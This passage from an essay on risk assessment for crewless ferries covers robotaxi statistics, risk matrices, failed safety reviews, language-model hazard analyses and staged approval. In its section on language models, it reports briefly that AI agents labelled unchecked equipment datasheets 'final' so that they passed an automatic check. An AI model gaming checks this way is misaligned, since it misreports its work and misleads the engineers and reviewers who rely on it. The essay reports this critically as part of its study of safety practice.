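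The total distance has since reached 271 million miles, close to the 275-million-mile benchmark, but not without a death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. A fair comparison has to include his death even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong, because the human death rate also includes people killed by their own mistakes. If this were the only death in 271 million miles, the upper bound would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, and Waymo would have to reach about 435 million miles with no further deaths to bring it down to 1.09.

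That comparison would still be rough, because the American rate covers every kind of road, while Waymo's data are for city streets and exclude motorways. About four fifths of the miles also date from after 2024, and the company has changed its cars during the record, for example after the San Francisco power cut. Even after hundreds of millions of miles on city streets, it paused its motorway service in May 2026 to improve how the cars deal with construction sites.

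Waymo's record therefore provides strong evidence about injuries on the streets where its cars drive, and the reduction in serious crashes suggests that deaths are probably lower too. It provides little evidence about other companies. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo because its competitors publish few or no mileage figures.

### Why ships will take longer

Autonomous ships have nothing like this record. Even MF Estelle has sailed with a deck officer on board. If a similar ferry ran for twelve hours a day for three years without a serious failure, it would have about 13,000 hours, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of one serious failure in about 4,400 hours, or one a year on that schedule. But somebody would have been on board during those hours to calm passengers and take over, so the record would be good evidence about the motors and the berthing software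 but weak evidence about what happens when nobody is there.

More ferries would help only if they were similar enough for their records to be combined. Waymo can add up the miles of many cars because they use closely related software and do the same task. A canal ferry in Trondheim, a catamaran in Stockholm and a cargo ship on the open sea differ in hull, software, traffic and staffing, so their total hours would mean little. Ships also meet dangerous situations less often than city cars do, so an assessor can learn little about rare encounters from many of their hours.

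An operator can learn faster by counting events that are more common than accidents, such as late responses from shore, lost connections and ships passing too close. A hundred such events give a usable rate. But to convert that rate into a rate of fatal accidents, someone has to estimate how often each kind of event would end in death, as the specialists did for Autosub3's faults. The operating record can replace some of the experts' guesses, usually those about frequent events, but experts still have to estimate the rare and serious ones.

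### Downer's argument about long service

Airliners seem to contradict this arithmetic, because few people doubt that they are extremely reliable even though no manufacturer tests a new model for a billion hours. John Downer, a sociologist who studies how experts make claims about dangerous technologies, argues that this confidence comes from the long service of similar designs rather than from tests and calculations before the first passenger flight. Manufacturers change little from one generation to the next, airlines fly each generation for millions of hours, and investigators study the accidents so that engineers can correct the causes. Most of a new model's design has therefore already been in service for decades.

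If Downer is right, better analysis cannot justify the same confidence in a technology without such a history. He is similarly sceptical of nuclear power. INRAG's *Empires built on sand*, a short notice from a group of nuclear risk specialists, says his paper with M.V. Ramana is about the "fundamental implausibility" of reactor safety assessments. A crewless ferry's safety would be even harder to assess than a reactor's, because the industry has less experience with such ferries.

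Littlewood and Strigini reached a partly similar view through mathematics. They accept that a series of small improvements, each left in service long enough to produce a convincing record, could lead from ordinary to extremely high reliability. The history of rockets also fits this view. In Benjamin and colleagues' comparison, Delta, which evolved from an older rocket, needed a much smaller margin for overlooked risks than the novel Space Shuttle.

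The Boeing 737 MAX is the obvious problem for Downer's claim, because it had a long line of predecessors and still crashed twice. His supporters could reply that the accidents confirm the claim, because MCAS, the software function involved in both crashes, was the part without a long history. This is a fair reply, but it makes the claim less useful before an accident, when an assessor needs to know which changes are small. Boeing's engineers thought they were making a modest change to a proven aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Even in a mechanical structure, strengthening one part can shift the load to another that was not designed for it.

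This judgement matters a great deal. In the calculation by Zhao and colleagues, even a 1% doubt about the new design made the result substantially worse. Expert judgement is therefore still needed when the old design has a long service record, but the experts have a narrower question to answer, which is whether a particular change matters. Engineers who know the old design are much more likely to get that right than to estimate the risk of a completely new system correctly.

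Robotaxis show another limit to Downer's claim. They had no long line of driverless predecessors, but their own record provided good evidence about injuries within a few years. Long service of similar designs seems necessary only when failures are so rare that a single design's record cannot establish their rate in a reasonable time. This applies to fatal ferry accidents but not to missed alarms or failed dockings.

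His argument also implies that airliners became reliable partly because engineers learned from earlier crashes. The first autonomous ferries will start with only the ordinary reliability of a new product, whatever their assessors calculate. Their designers can use the records of hulls, batteries and electric motors from existing ships, but there are no such records for the detection software or the shore operator's job, which account for most of the experts' disagreement.

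## Following a method mechanically

A team follows a method mechanically when it completes the steps without asking whether their assumptions fit the system. An assessor with no records for the detection software or the shore operator's job can still give every hazard on a standard worksheet a frequency, a severity and a colour. The result looks much like the worksheet for a ship with decades of failure records. Hoem took her warning about this from a 2019 article by David Elms, a New Zealand engineer who considers risk methods powerful but full of traps.

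### Elms's doubts about risk analysis

Elms has three main worries about risk analysis. Analysts rarely have precise information, so they estimate likelihoods and consequences, and their biases affect the results. They can calculate risk only for the events in their model, and an event they left out may do the most harm. The results also become unreliable when analysts combine a very small probability with a very large consequence.

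A short calculation shows why. Suppose an analyst finds that a ferry has a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills everyone on board. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the analyst overlooked something, and that in this case the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11/1,000,000

This total is eleven times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The analyst could work for months on refining the original calculation without changing the total much.

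As Elms (2017) argues in *Risk and its risks*, such limits remain even when people manage risk well. He also mentions correlation, which matters when things that an analyst treated as independent fail together. He wants engineers to keep using risk analysis, but to base it on systems thinking and make sure that its users understand its limits.

In some situations, Elms prefers resilience to risk analysis. Elms and Brown (2011) describe two strategies for safety in *Tales of the unexpected*. Engineers can make failure less likely or limit the harm when it happens. They argue that failure surprises the people involved, and that many failures, possibly most, stem from the models engineers use. To make a failure less likely, a team needs to know what could cause it, but it can sometimes limit the harm without knowing the cause. For example, a rescue boat that can reach a ferry within ten minutes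 helps whether the ferry stopped because of a log, a software fault or something nobody thought of.

Resilience also depends on assumptions. One rescue boat is not enough if fog stops every ferry in the harbour, and ten minutes may be too long to wait during a fire. A team still has to find hazards to decide what help passengers might need, but it depends much less on knowing whether a breakdown will happen once in 50 years or once in 5,000.

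### Assumptions from other ships

Casualty statistics sort ship accidents into categories such as collision, grounding and fire. A team that uses these as the headings of its hazard list will look for ways a ferry could collide, run aground or burn. It may not think of a passenger collapsing on a ferry without staff, because the ferry itself would be safe and none of the headings covers the first aid that a deck officer used to give.

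Acceptance criteria can also rest on old assumptions. Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues point out in *A methodology to define risk matrices* that the IMO's risk limits are for crewed ships and typically cover a ship's total risk. An assessor therefore cannot apply them directly to a single failure, such as a lost connection to shore, until someone has decided how many serious failures the total must be divided among.

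Bolbot and colleagues follow guidance from aviation and assume that a ship has at most ten failures that can cause deaths. If the limit for the whole ship is one death in 10,000 years, the limit for each failure is then one death in 100,000 years. But if a ferry has 40 such failures and each just meets its limit, the total risk is four times the ship's limit, even though every row of the worksheet passes. Bolbot and colleagues state their assumption, so a reader can challenge it, but someone who later copies the limits into another project may not know about it.

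A formula can also give a strange answer when an analyst uses it alone. To find how often a fatal accident may happen, Bolbot and colleagues first divide the tolerable risk for one person by the share of the year that this person is exposed:

permitted frequency = tolerable individual risk / exposure

Suppose the tolerable risk is one in 10,000 a year, and the most frequent passenger spends 20 minutes a day on the ferry for 250 days. That is about 83 hours, or 0.95% of the year, so the formula permits one fatal accident in about 95 years. If the operator shortens the crossing so that the same passenger spends 10 minutes a day on board, the formula permits one in about 48 years, which is twice as often, even if the ferry runs all day and is just as full as before.

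Bolbot and colleagues address this by adding a limit for societal risk, the combined risk to everyone exposed. When they applied both limits to a crewless ship on inland waterways, the ratings were stricter than those in earlier studies. An analyst who used only the first formula could have approved a more dangerous ship without making any arithmetical mistake.

Generic failure rates, which analysts take from databases of similar equipment, can reflect maintenance that an autonomous system won't receive. The rate for a ship's pump probably comes from pumps that an engineer checked every day and repaired before they failed. The same pump on a crewless ferry might run for weeks between inspections. If an analyst copies the rate without asking about maintenance, the fault tree may understate how often the ferry's pump will fail.

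### Columns that need a number

A frequency column has a space for every hazard, including those whose frequency nobody knows. An empty space looks like unfinished work, so a team may enter a value from the middle of the scale. Readers then can't tell that the value is a guess, which is also a problem with a risk index.

Real data can be just as misleading if nobody asks how they were collected. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe a calculation that NASA used shortly before it lost the Space Shuttle Columbia. It gave a 99% probability that no foam would break off a certain part of the fuel tank. The analysts had left out several known losses of foam and counted flights with no record of a loss as flights without one, even though on many flights nobody had observed or recorded the state of the foam. The accident investigators later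 put the chance of a loss at about 10%, rather than the 1% implied by NASA's calculation.

A weak number can also seem more reliable as it passes from one organisation to the next. GS Yuasa, which makes the lithium-ion batteries for the Boeing 787 airliner, drove a steel nail through one cell in 2006 to cause a short circuit, and concluded that such a fault would not spread to other cells or start a fire. Thales, which designed the subsystem, used GS Yuasa's figures in its fault tree and FMEA. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's.

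Rae and Alexander report that the assessment put the chance of a cell releasing smoke below one in ten billion per flight hour. In January 2013, two batteries failed in this way within the first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of even one such failure in that time would have been about one in 190,000. Four organisations had apparently agreed that the battery was safe, but their agreement rested largely on one properly documented test.

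### What risk matrices get wrong

A risk matrix is a table with bands of frequency along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as green, yellow or red. Bolbot and colleagues note that the IMO's guidance strongly recommends matrices and that designers of autonomous ships may have to use one early in a project. Yet they found no maritime rules or guidance on how to choose the bands and ratings for a particular problem, and they warn that an arbitrary matrix can mislead designers and decision-makers. According to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, the Norwegian oil industry's NORSOK standards also recommend matrices for most of the risk analyses they illustrate.

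Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these tables and complained that little research had tested whether they improve decisions. One of his objections is that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. In the following example, two frequency bands meet at 0.01 events a year, and both events fall in the severity band for 1 to 10 deaths.

| | Event A | Event B |
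|---|---|---|
| Frequency per year | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Average number of deaths | 9 | 1.1 |
| Frequency band | Lower | Higher |
| Severity band | 1 to 10 deaths | 1 to 10 deaths |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.081 | 0.012 |

Event B gets the higher priority because it is in the higher frequency band, but event A has an expected loss nearly seven times as large. The two frequencies are almost the same but fall on opposite sides of a band boundary, and the large difference in deaths doesn't affect the ranking because both death tolls fall within one band. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats another of Cox's examples, in which an American military standard reverses the priority of two fuel leaks in the same way.

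How bad this can get depends on the width of the bands. The IMO's matrix has logarithmic scales. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten and the analyst adds the frequency and severity band numbers to get a priority. Two events in the same cell can then differ in expected loss by a factor of almost 100, and an event can have up to ten times the expected loss of another whose priority is one step higher. Events whose priorities are at least two steps apart are in the right order if the frequency and severity estimates are right.

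Narrower bands would make the reversals smaller, but only if experts could place each hazard in the correct band, which is hard to do for a new system. The teams that analysed the ammonia store sometimes differed by factors of thousands, so narrower bands would have given them more ways to disagree without improving their estimates.

The problem matters most for hazards that can have the same risk index, such as frequent hand injuries and a rare collision. On a matrix, they lie along a diagonal where the priorities are equal or nearly equal. The position of the borders can then determine which hazard the designers deal with first.

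Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management for practitioners, defends matrices as an aid to discussion. He says they keep workshop participants on track and produce quick results, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also admits that users who are inexperienced, biased or have an agenda can produce misleading ratings. His argument is a good defence of using a matrix during a workshop, because an engineer and a mariner who choose different cells have to explain why, and one of them may know something the other does not. It is a much weaker defence of sending a regulator only the coloured table, which leaves out those explanations.

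### Safety work that changes nobody's mind

Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people more confidence than its findings justify. It has three features: someone carries out a specific activity, such as a test or workshop; people intend or believe that it will provide new information about safety; and the decision-makers' beliefs about safety stay the same. It is a different failure if nobody does the test, or if the test reveals a danger and managers ignore it.

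Their clearest example for anyone who relies on workshops comes from Australia. In 2009, the government began to subsidise home insulation, which brought many untrained workers into the industry. At an early meeting, industry representatives raised the risk of electrocution from reflective foil and described deaths in New Zealand. Officials then held workshops with outside consultants to prepare a risk register, but the finished register omitted training, competence and safety at work. Four installers died between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them electrocuted after using metal staples with the foil.

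The consultants told the later inquiry that they had only run the process and that the department had identified the risks. Officials said they were not experts in the risks and had hired the consultants for that reason. A workshop can therefore have a facilitator, participants and a complete register even if no one in it feels responsible for knowing the subject. Rae and Alexander say the process destroyed knowledge people already had.

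Other cases show how people can explain away an unwelcome result. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the crew tested whether a cement barrier was keeping oil and gas out of a well. The pressure in the drill pipe rose when it should have stayed at zero. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", measured the pressure in a different pipe and took the low reading as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The blowout that followed killed 11 people. The rig's blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency, also failed. A 472-page risk assessment of its control system had not considered the way the device failed.

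Rae and Alexander suggest several causes, including strong confidence before the work begins, a schedule that leaves no time to deal with bad news, and a shift of attention from safety to compliance. A team can more easily show that it held a hazard workshop than that the workshop made a ferry safer. Rae and Alexander rightly call these causes cautious hypotheses. They chose four well-documented failures and could look for mistakes with hindsight, so their study cannot show how common the problem is or how often the same conditions do no harm.

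Their third feature is also hard to apply before an accident. If a ferry really is safe, a good test may confirm what everyone already believed. An assessor can instead ask how likely the activity would be to give a different result if the ferry were dangerous. Suppose a review approves every safe design and 95% of dangerous ones. Someone who thought a design had a 50% chance of being safe should, after approval, raise this only to

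1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

If the review approved only 10% of dangerous designs, the same approval would raise the probability to about 91%, yet the two certificates could look identical. A project can get some evidence of which kind of review it has by writing down in advance which findings would delay the launch. If nobody can name one, the review is probably close to the 95% case.

### The case for procedure

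Experts can dismiss a correct warning that a rigid procedure would have preserved, so it would be wrong to conclude that they should rely less on procedure and more on judgement. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew would have had to record a failure if they had applied the test's criteria strictly. During Columbia's last flight, engineers studying the foam damage used a computer tool that indicated dangerous damage, but they believed the tool was too cautious and judged the damage acceptable.

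But fixed rules do not always help. The Deepwater Horizon team also used a decision tree to choose which tests to run. The tree was too general to account for local conditions, and a crew that could have done another check of the cement went back to shore without doing it. When a test suits the problem, people should not change its criteria after seeing the result, but they should question a general rule for choosing tests before they begin.

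Structured methods also help people remember what they know. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) combines HAZOP with UML, a standard set of diagrams that software engineers use. One diagram might show, in order, the messages that pass between a robot and a person. The analyst applies a table of guide words to each message, which raises questions such as what happens if the message does not arrive or arrives too late. On a ferry, the method would lead a team to ask about a missing request for help even if everyone had been thinking about false alarms.

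The method is simple to learn, and analysts can use it in the first stage of development. Its main limit is that they need a high level of expertise to identify hazards from the completed tables. A novice can combine "late" with "request for help", but only someone who knows the canal can work out that a 30-second delay is harmless at the landing stage and dangerous under a bridge where tour boats pass.

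Procedures also make the work easier for others to check. If a worksheet gives a reason for each rating, a mariner who missed the workshop can see where the team assumed that the operator would respond within a minute. An expert's overall verdict that the ferry is "safe enough" contains nothing so specific to challenge. Rules such as those of Khastgir and colleagues for car hazards also reduce differences caused by wording.

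A team needs both procedure and judgement, and can reasonably use them at different times. Before starting, it should ask which of the method's assumptions fail for a vessel without a crew. While working, it should complete every step, even those that seem tedious, because people tend to skip questions whose answers they think they know. Afterwards, someone should ask whether anything important does not fit in the table.

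### Hazard analyses written by language models

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have made it much easier to complete the steps. They generate text from patterns learned from large collections of writing, and can fill in a hazard worksheet within minutes. In an early experiment, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had a human analyst discuss possible causes of hazards with ChatGPT for three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. They assessed the quality of the answers and concluded that such models may be useful in supporting an analyst. The models have improved a great deal since, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

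Later projects gave language models more of the work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built free software that uses these models to carry out parts of an STPA. They tested it on real analyses by engineers and researchers and reported high accuracy. The software can save time on routine work, but the test used systems that people had already analysed. A model that does well on them may still miss a hazard that no earlier analysis contains.

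The most detailed recent test is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It collected 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial car projects, all about one malfunction in which a car produces drive force that nobody asked for. Certified safety engineers had written the analyses, and two engineers reviewed each case. *SAFARI* used 1,000 of the cases to test nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Given a description of the situation, such as the speeds, road and weather, the models had to describe the hazard and rate severity, exposure and controllability under ISO 26262, the car safety standard, which uses these ratings to determine a safety integrity level.

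Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible descriptions of hazards but rate risks poorly. Even the descriptions were seriously weak on the chain of causes that leads from the malfunction to the accident. A language model, whose scores agreed well with those of certified engineers, scored each answer against the engineers' version. The best score for the chain of causes was only 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. The models scored close to 1 for naming the people at risk, but the description they received already included the other road users.

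The table compares the ratings with those from a few simple rules, such as always choosing the highest severity if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The scores are macro-F1 values, where 1 is perfect. Each level of a rating gets a score based on how often the model is right when it chooses that level and what share of the cases at that level it finds. These scores are then averaged, so rare levels count as much as common ones. Wu and colleagues tested each model with two kinds of prompt, which makes 18 combinations.

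| Rating | Best model | Simple rules | Combinations the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| Safety integrity level | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

One of the prompts asked the models to write out their reasoning first. Engineers can read this reasoning, but the prompt increased the most dangerous kind of mistake. The models wrongly decided that a hazard needed only ordinary quality management in 41% of the cases where engineers had required more, compared with 15% without the written reasoning. One model's overall accuracy rose from 24% to 53% with this prompt, perhaps partly because ordinary quality management is a common answer in the collection. A manager who looked only at accuracy could have chosen a prompt that made models more likely to miss serious risks.

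Two examples show what went wrong. In one, the engineers described a car driving downhill towards another vehicle, while the model's description mentioned a "straight urban road" and left out the slope and the distance. The scenario printed in the article does not mention a slope either, so the engineers may have had information that the model lacked. In the other, a car was already slowing down when a person crossed 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought the driver could easily avoid an accident and assigned level B. The model gave the worst rating for controllability and assigned level D, the most demanding. This mistake erred on the side of caution, but it would have created a lot of unnecessary work for the manufacturer.

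The engineers' ratings are also judgements. Wu and colleagues report that the two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the entries, but both were checking existing analyses and would probably have agreed less if each had started from scratch. No engineer was scored using only the short description the models received, so part of the gap may reflect missing information. Differences in how companies use the scale may also contribute. Even so, the models did not reliably do what the industry would expect of a safety engineer. Newer models may do better, but measuring any improvement would require a new test.

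The test also left out finding hazards, the step that matters most for a new system. Every case began with a malfunction that engineers had already identified, so a model could get a perfect score without finding any hazard that was not in its instructions.

### A complete form and an incomplete analysis

STPA is well suited to automation because its steps are regular. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model first lists the losses, hazards and controllers. The program then creates four spaces for each control action, one for each way an action can be unsafe under STPA, and the model has to fill each space or explain why it does not apply. A ferry with five controllers and six actions for each would have 120 spaces. The model cannot skip any of them, as a tired analyst might.

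The program creates spaces in the table only for controllers on the list. If the model leaves out the harbour authority, which can order ferries to stop, the finished table will have no gaps but will contain nothing about a late or mistaken order. Software can guarantee that every space is filled, but drawing up the list depends on knowing how the harbour works.

Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that such tools may also cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, or produce requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". The researchers wrote 21 principles to counter these faults and included them in the model's instructions. In a trial with 20 difficult prompts, the average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no such difference. Their software also checks the results for vague wording, unverified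 standards and missing links. It will not produce or email a PDF report until someone has corrected the errors or given a reason for overriding the check.

These are sensible precautions against sloppy work, but a search for suspicious words can't show whether a clearly written requirement is the right one. The score measures how the tool behaves with difficult prompts, not whether it would find the hazards that experienced engineers find. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an apparent improvement in an earlier experiment disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled conditions.

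*ChemE-as-Code* (2026) shows how finished such an analysis can look. AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out a series of tasks, designed an ammonia plant and wrote a HAZOP for it. They divided the plant into 16 parts and recorded 67 deviations, 72 scenarios, 59 safeguards and 46 recommended actions. They made 104 risk ratings, 15 of them "very high", using a matrix that the project had assumed. Every entry is labelled as an agent's proposal. According to the document, no HAZOP team has met and nobody has accepted any of the ratings.

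Those labels matter because a reader who saw only the tables could easily think a team had spent days on them. The project also gives a small example of compliance replacing safety. Its rules said that an equipment datasheet must remain a draft until someone has checked it, but a reviewer found that the datasheets were labelled "final", which had allowed them to pass an automatic check. Software agents, like people, can evidently satisfy the form of a requirement while missing its purpose.

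### What the models add, and what experts must still do

A model doesn't have to be better than an expert to be useful. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that its value depends on whether it misses different things than people do. Suppose a team overlooks 20% of a ferry's hazards and a model overlooks 50%. If their omissions are independent, together they will miss only 10%, so adding the model halves the number of overlooked hazards. If the model finds only hazards that the team has already listed, together they will still miss 20%.

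According to the article, a model's errors should be largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. This is plausible for things people know but forget, since a model does not get tired and can suggest omitted doses or a flat battery as readily at the end of a long list as at the beginning. It is less plausible for things nobody has recorded, because a model learns from documents, and no document describes how shore operators behave after five years of supervising crewless ferries. On such questions, the model and the experts probably lack the same knowledge.

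A model may therefore give workshop participants knowledge they lack without adding any to the field. If none of them has worked in fire safety, a suggestion about smoke in the control centre could be new and valuable to them. Someone who knows about fires then has to decide whether it applies. The experiments give little reason to think a model can supply the missing evidence about a new kind of work. They also give good reason not to let it choose the final ratings.

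People who saw a shortened fault tree for a car did not notice how much it left out, and experts in a workshop could likewise overlook what is missing from a polished list of a hundred hazards. They should therefore write their own list before they read the model's, as with a second team.

Checking a language model's output takes more time than producing it. The analyses by Tetteh and colleagues contained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. At five minutes each, an engineer would need just over 15 hours to check 183 of them, compared with the two hours that Hoem's group had for its whole workshop. Reviewers on a project that adopts a language model to save time will be tempted to skim, and their signatures would then raise confidence in an analysis they had not properly checked.

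Some checks are fairly simple, such as looking up every standard the model cites and comparing its list of controllers with the concept of operations. An expert can also ask which entries would change if the ferry had a crew. If hardly any would, the model has probably produced a general analysis of small passenger boats. Ratings that depend on how people react need closer attention because controllability was one of the models' weakest points. Finding omissions is harder still, and requires the mariners, control-room staff and rescue workers a ferry project would have invited anyway.

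## Approving and revising the system while knowledge is still thin

Some gaps in an expert assessment will close only once the ferry is in service, so a maritime authority can't wait for a complete assessment before deciding. It can refuse the ferry or let it sail under conditions that reflect how little anyone knows. Conditional approval works only if the assessment shows which conclusions have weak support and someone keeps revising it after the first voyage.

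### Rating the knowledge behind a probability

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, recommends that analysts report the strength of their knowledge next to each probability. In a version that he and Roger Flage published in 2009, the analyst considers four things:

- whether the assumptions are reasonable or greatly simplify reality
- whether there are enough reliable and relevant data
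- whether the experts agree
- whether people understand the process well enough to have models that predict it accurately

Knowledge is strong if all four answers are favourable and weak if any of them is clearly unfavourable. Anything in between is medium.

Suppose experts expect a motor failure in mid-canal once in 20 years, and expect a shore operator to steer the wrong ferry equally often. The motor estimate might rest on strong knowledge, because engineers have records of thousands of similar motors and know how they wear out. The operator estimate has no data or tested model behind it. The rating shows this difference, which a risk matrix would hide.

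Aven also suggests how a decision-maker should use the rating. A calculated risk below the limit is acceptable if the knowledge is strong. If the knowledge is not strong and the risk is below the limit by only a small or moderate margin, the decision-maker should treat the risk as too high and ask for further measures. If the knowledge is weak, the decision-maker should give the calculation little weight even when the margin is large. With a limit of one fatal accident in 10,000 years, a ferry at one in 15,000 with medium knowledge would therefore fail, while a figure of one in 500,000 with weak knowledge would not be enough to show that the risk is acceptable. Benjamin and colleagues increase the calculated risk by adding a margin for overlooked hazards, whereas Aven keeps the figure and uses the rating to limit what people may conclude from it.

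The rating is itself an expert judgement, and its weakest criterion for a new technology is agreement among experts. If five people from the same ferry laboratory all guess 1% without ever having seen a control centre at work, their agreement still counts in favour of the figure. In later versions, assessors also consider whether anyone has checked the knowledge for gaps, which helps if outsiders do the checking.

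Nearly every judgement about a crewless ferry's shore operator will be weakly supported at first. An authority that strictly followed Aven's rule could not approve the ferry on calculations alone. It would also have to ask what protects the passengers if the figures are wrong, and how soon anyone would notice the error.

### A register of assumptions

The operating company needs a written list of the assessment's assumptions so that it can notice in time if one is failing. In the early 1990s, analysts at RAND described a planning method for the US Army that uses such a list. Planners list the assumptions that a plan depends on, choose "signposts" that would show that an assumption was failing, and prepare actions in advance. A ferry project can do the same with its risk assessment.

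The assumption that the operator ashore will have time for every ferry needs an entry. Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) examined it for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) in *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*. Their example was a fleet of three identical crewless ships on the route between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn, with one bridge operator and one engine operator ashore. Industry experts listed hazards in a two-day workshop, and the analysts used the results to build a fault tree for a collision. The main risks included an operator missing an alarm in a flood of others, being busy with a more urgent task, or being out of the room.

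The table shows how a register entry might look for a small ferry fleet. The numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | One operator can answer every call for help within 60 seconds |
| Reason for the limit | A ferry that loses thrust 45 metres from a bridge, in a current of 0.5 metres per second, reaches it in 90 seconds. The operator needs 30 seconds to understand the problem and act |
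| What depends on it | The probability of a late response in the fault tree, and the decision to sail without crew |
| Evidence | Simulator sessions with one ferry |
| Strength of knowledge | Weak |
| Sign that it is failing | Two calls overlap, or an answer takes more than 40 seconds |
| Planned response to a sign | The company reviews the recording within a week and adds a second operator if there are three signs in a month |
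| Planned response to an answer after 60 seconds | Staff return to the ferries the same day |
| Person responsible | The head of the control centre, by name |

Writing the entry already allows a rough check. Suppose that each ferry calls twice in a twelve-hour day and that each call occupies the operator for four minutes. If there is only one ferry, no other ferry can keep it waiting. With two ferries, the operator is busy with the other one for 8 minutes out of 720, or 1.1% of the time. The two ferries make 120 calls in a 30-day month, so about 1.3 of them find the operator occupied. A call that arrives in the first three minutes of another four-minute call has to wait more than a minute, which is true of three quarters of the overlapping calls:

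120 × 8/720 × 3/4 = 1 late answer a month

With three ferries, the same calculation gives three late answers a month. The total rises in proportion to the number of pairs of ferries, so six ferries would produce about 15. The assumption is therefore safe only for a single ferry, at least if the operator can't interrupt a call to take another.

These figures also assume that the ferries call independently. If fog makes all three call at once, the last one waits eight minutes. An assessor who looked only at average workload would find nothing wrong, since three ferries occupy the operator for just 24 minutes a day.

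Øie and colleagues propose several remedies, and the entry makes it easier to see which would help. They recommend keeping an off-duty operator on call, which is useful if the person on duty falls ill but not if a ferry will hit a bridge in 90 seconds. They also suggest teaching the engine operator to supervise navigation. This could help within seconds, but a loss of thrust would keep the engine operator busy too. Finally, they propose that a critical event on one ship should automatically send the others into a safe state. The operator could then concentrate on one vessel, but on passenger ferries, people would be waiting on three stationary boats instead of one.

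The entry covers only the calls for help that a ferry makes. Øie and colleagues regard undetected failures as a major concern, because a ship that misses an object without detecting the error raises no alarm. The register therefore needs a separate entry for the assumption that a ferry can detect when it needs help. That entry would also have a different sign of failure, such as an officer on board taking control when the software had reported no problem.

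Nobody can watch every assumption in an assessment. Aven suggests asking how far reality might depart from each one, how likely that is, how much the departure would change the risk, and how good the knowledge behind these answers is. An assumption needs no signpost if it could be badly wrong without affecting the passengers. The register will still omit assumptions that seem too obvious to write down, such as the assumption that the operator is watching the right canal.

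### Approval in stages

A signpost is most useful if someone can still prevent harm when it appears. Staged approval keeps such a person in place at first and removes that protection only as evidence accumulates. MF Estelle has begun this way.

The table sets out one possible sequence for a canal ferry.

| Stage | Limits | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety operator on board | One ferry, one route, daylight, light wind | A review of every intervention, and tests of every failure that should make the ferry stop |
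| Shore operator in charge, officer on board as a backup | The same route, then darkness and busy days, one condition at a time | Answers to real and staged calls within the limit, including on long quiet shifts, and rescue drills with passengers |
| Shore operator alone | One ferry, with a rescue boat nearby | No open signposts, and records of calls, lost connections and passenger emergencies |
| More ferries per operator | One ferry added at a time | A new calculation of overlapping calls, checked against the records |

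The middle of the sequence matters most, provided that the officer on board doesn't take over too early. If the officer agrees not to intervene before a defined point, such as a minimum distance from another boat, the shore operator does the real job until then and the company can measure the operator's performance. That point has to leave the officer enough time to act, so the trial won't show how the last few seconds would have gone. The company can test those by replaying the recorded situation in a simulator.

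Six genuine calls a day give 180 in a month. If operators answered none of them late, the rule of three would put the upper bound on late answers at 1.7% of calls, or about 37 of the 2,190 calls in a year. A project can stage test calls to collect more data, but operators who know that most calls are tests may treat a real one as another exercise.

The limits should include fleet size because some failures, like Waymo's backlog in San Francisco, appear only in a fleet. In the worked example, the number of ferries is the condition that matters most, so an approval for "remote supervision" should specify it.

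It is hard to make a company return to an earlier stage of approval. By the time a signpost indicates that the crew should return, the company may have dismissed them, sold tickets and published a timetable. The authority should therefore include the conditions for returning to an earlier stage in the approval, before service starts. It is also safer if someone who does not work for the company decides whether those conditions have been met.

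### What the international code for autonomous ships requires

The International Maritime Organization now has such a procedure. Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* at its meeting of 13 to 22 May 2026. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), the Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument so that member states could test it before making it binding.

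The Code covers cargo ships, so national authorities still decide how to regulate crewless passenger ferries. IMO also invites governments to apply the Code, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, but this doesn't extend it to passenger ships. Under the Code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times. The master may work from a control centre but should be on board whenever crew or other persons are. If a country applied the Code to ferries, this requirement, read literally, would rule out carrying passengers without a master on board.

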